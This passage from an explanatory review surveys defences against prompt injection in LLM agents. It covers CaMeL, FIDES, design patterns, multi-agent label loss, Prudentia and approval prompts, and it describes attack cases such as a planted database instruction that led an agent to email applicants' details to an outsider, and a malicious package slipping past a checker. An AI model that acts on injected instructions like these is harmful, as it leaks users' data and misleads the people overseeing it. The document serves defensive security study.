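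FIDES returns to provenance tracking that covers only explicit data flows. Costa and colleagues accept that an attacker may learn something from which tools the agent calls, because blocking this leak would prevent the agent from taking almost any outside action after reading a secret.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They suggest building agents for particular jobs, with a common rule that untrusted input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns:

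| Pattern | How it works | What outside text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing in the model's choice, unless it is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | The values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer for that document |
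| Dual model | One model plans and another reads | The values that the planner passes on unseen |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The results that the model still reads |

The first pattern simply applies least privilege, and most of the others also protect the plan from what the agent reads. Context minimisation is instead meant to stop users from manipulating the system. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and include text meant to produce a huge discount. The software turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's words before the model presents the offers.

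Map-reduce suits a request to collect this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and returns only yes or no, and the agent then sends the files marked yes. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a malicious file can at most get itself marked as an invoice, as a real invoice would be. This protects Alice's other files, but it doesn't stop the fraudster's forged invoice from being sent.

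An action selector could protect the payment itself. Alice would choose "pay this purchase order", and the company's code would take the account number and the amount from its own records. No model would read the invoice before the payment. The company would lose an assistant that can handle unusual bills, but most of the work is ordinary bills.

### Labels lost between agents

These guarantees may not hold when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL, without any policies on the values. A user asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An agent retrieved the applications from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction, and an orchestrator had them summarised. Both kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into a written request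 to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and so added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

A policy that checked where the recipient's address came from might not have helped, because the address now appeared to come from the user. The software had lost the label for the address's origin when passing it between two agents, much as the payment in Surapani and colleagues' example lost the user's original limit.

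Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired the problem by sending trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, with the labels attached. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the repair. The measured gain over ordinary CaMeL is tiny, but the repair could matter more against an attacker who knew about the boundary and targeted it. The agents completed fewer tasks with the repair, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

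*DelegateGuard* (2026) comes closest to restoring capabilities in the classical sense. It gives each agent a grant tied to the purpose of the task, and software controls which destinations the agent may reach, whether it may pass the grant on, and whether the grant remains valid after someone revokes it. The paper also proves that if an outsider can observe a permitted destination, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of messages can prevent a leak there. An agent that may email the printer can send it anything, so the company would still need to check the contents of each message.

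### Agents that have to act on what they read

The main objection to designs with a fixed plan is that useful agents often have to change their plans because of something they read. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, give the example of a programming agent that runs into an error. It can't know in advance which files it will have to inspect or change, and an ordinary fault, such as missing software, can break its plan. They also argue that benchmarks understate this problem, because only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan or policy. If so, CaMeL's completion rates, which are already low, would overstate how well it copes with less predictable work.

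In CaMeL, a fixed plan can still contain alternatives, and what the agent reads can decide between them. Version B's program could pay the printer if the invoice matches the purchase order and ask Alice if it doesn't. But the planner has to write each alternative in advance. If Alice asks the assistant to carry out the tasks in a note, the planner cannot plan them until something reads the note.

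FIDES would let the planner receive a restricted answer about the note, but it may leave out what the planner needs. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that compressing everything the quarantined model has seen into a restricted reply often makes agents less useful, or forces developers to design a separate procedure for each kind of task. Loosening the restriction would help, but it would also give an attacker more opportunity to influence the planner.

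Xiang and colleagues would let plans and policies change, with a separate check on each change. Because fixed rules cannot cover every case, they accept that a language model may have to do some of the checking. It would see only a short structured record of the proposed change, not the web page or email that prompted it. This should make the checker harder to manipulate, but it could still approve a bad change. For example, a page might recommend a malicious software package that is relevant to the task, and the package's name would look normal in the record. Xiang and colleagues would leave some of these cases to a person. Their position paper does not measure how well this arrangement works.

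Microsoft researchers Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reply in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair. Earlier studies compared a protected agent that could not ask a person for approval with an unprotected one that in effect had every action approved. Many products already ask a person before a consequential action. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, runs read-only tools without asking but asks before using others. The researchers instead count the tasks an agent can finish without asking anyone. With the o3-mini model, the share was 24.3% for a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action, 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, their improved version of FIDES.

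Prudentia's planner receives the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. It can also prompt Alice to endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an email containing ten tasks requires one answer from her instead of ten. With o4-mini, the average number of approval requests across the benchmark fell from 36.8 to 19.2, while the share of tasks completed fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

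This is a strong reply where the alternative is constant approval, since people grow careless when software asks them too often. But Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop every harmful action that reached them, and Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through. Each answer also matters more with endorsement, because if Alice endorses an email without noticing a hidden eleventh task, the system will treat that task as trusted too.

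Dongol answers a related complaint, that strict security would forbid disclosures the user wants. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to send her availability to anyone who requests a meeting. Under non-interference, this assistant would be insecure, because a stranger's email can make it reveal private data. Under relative security it is secure, because an attacker could get the same information by sending a genuine request. It would not be secure if the attacker's email also obtained a password reset code, because a genuine meeting request would not have revealed the code. The definition allows what an agent reads to change what it does, as long as the user's instructions already provided for the change.

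How much usefulness a company gives up depends on the job. Paying invoices is routine, and most of the relevant facts are already in the company's own records, so a fixed plan with a check on the account number loses little. When the job is handling Alice's inbox, the emails determine what needs doing, so each design either requires more input from Alice, leaves some tasks undone, or lets a stranger's words influence what the system does next.
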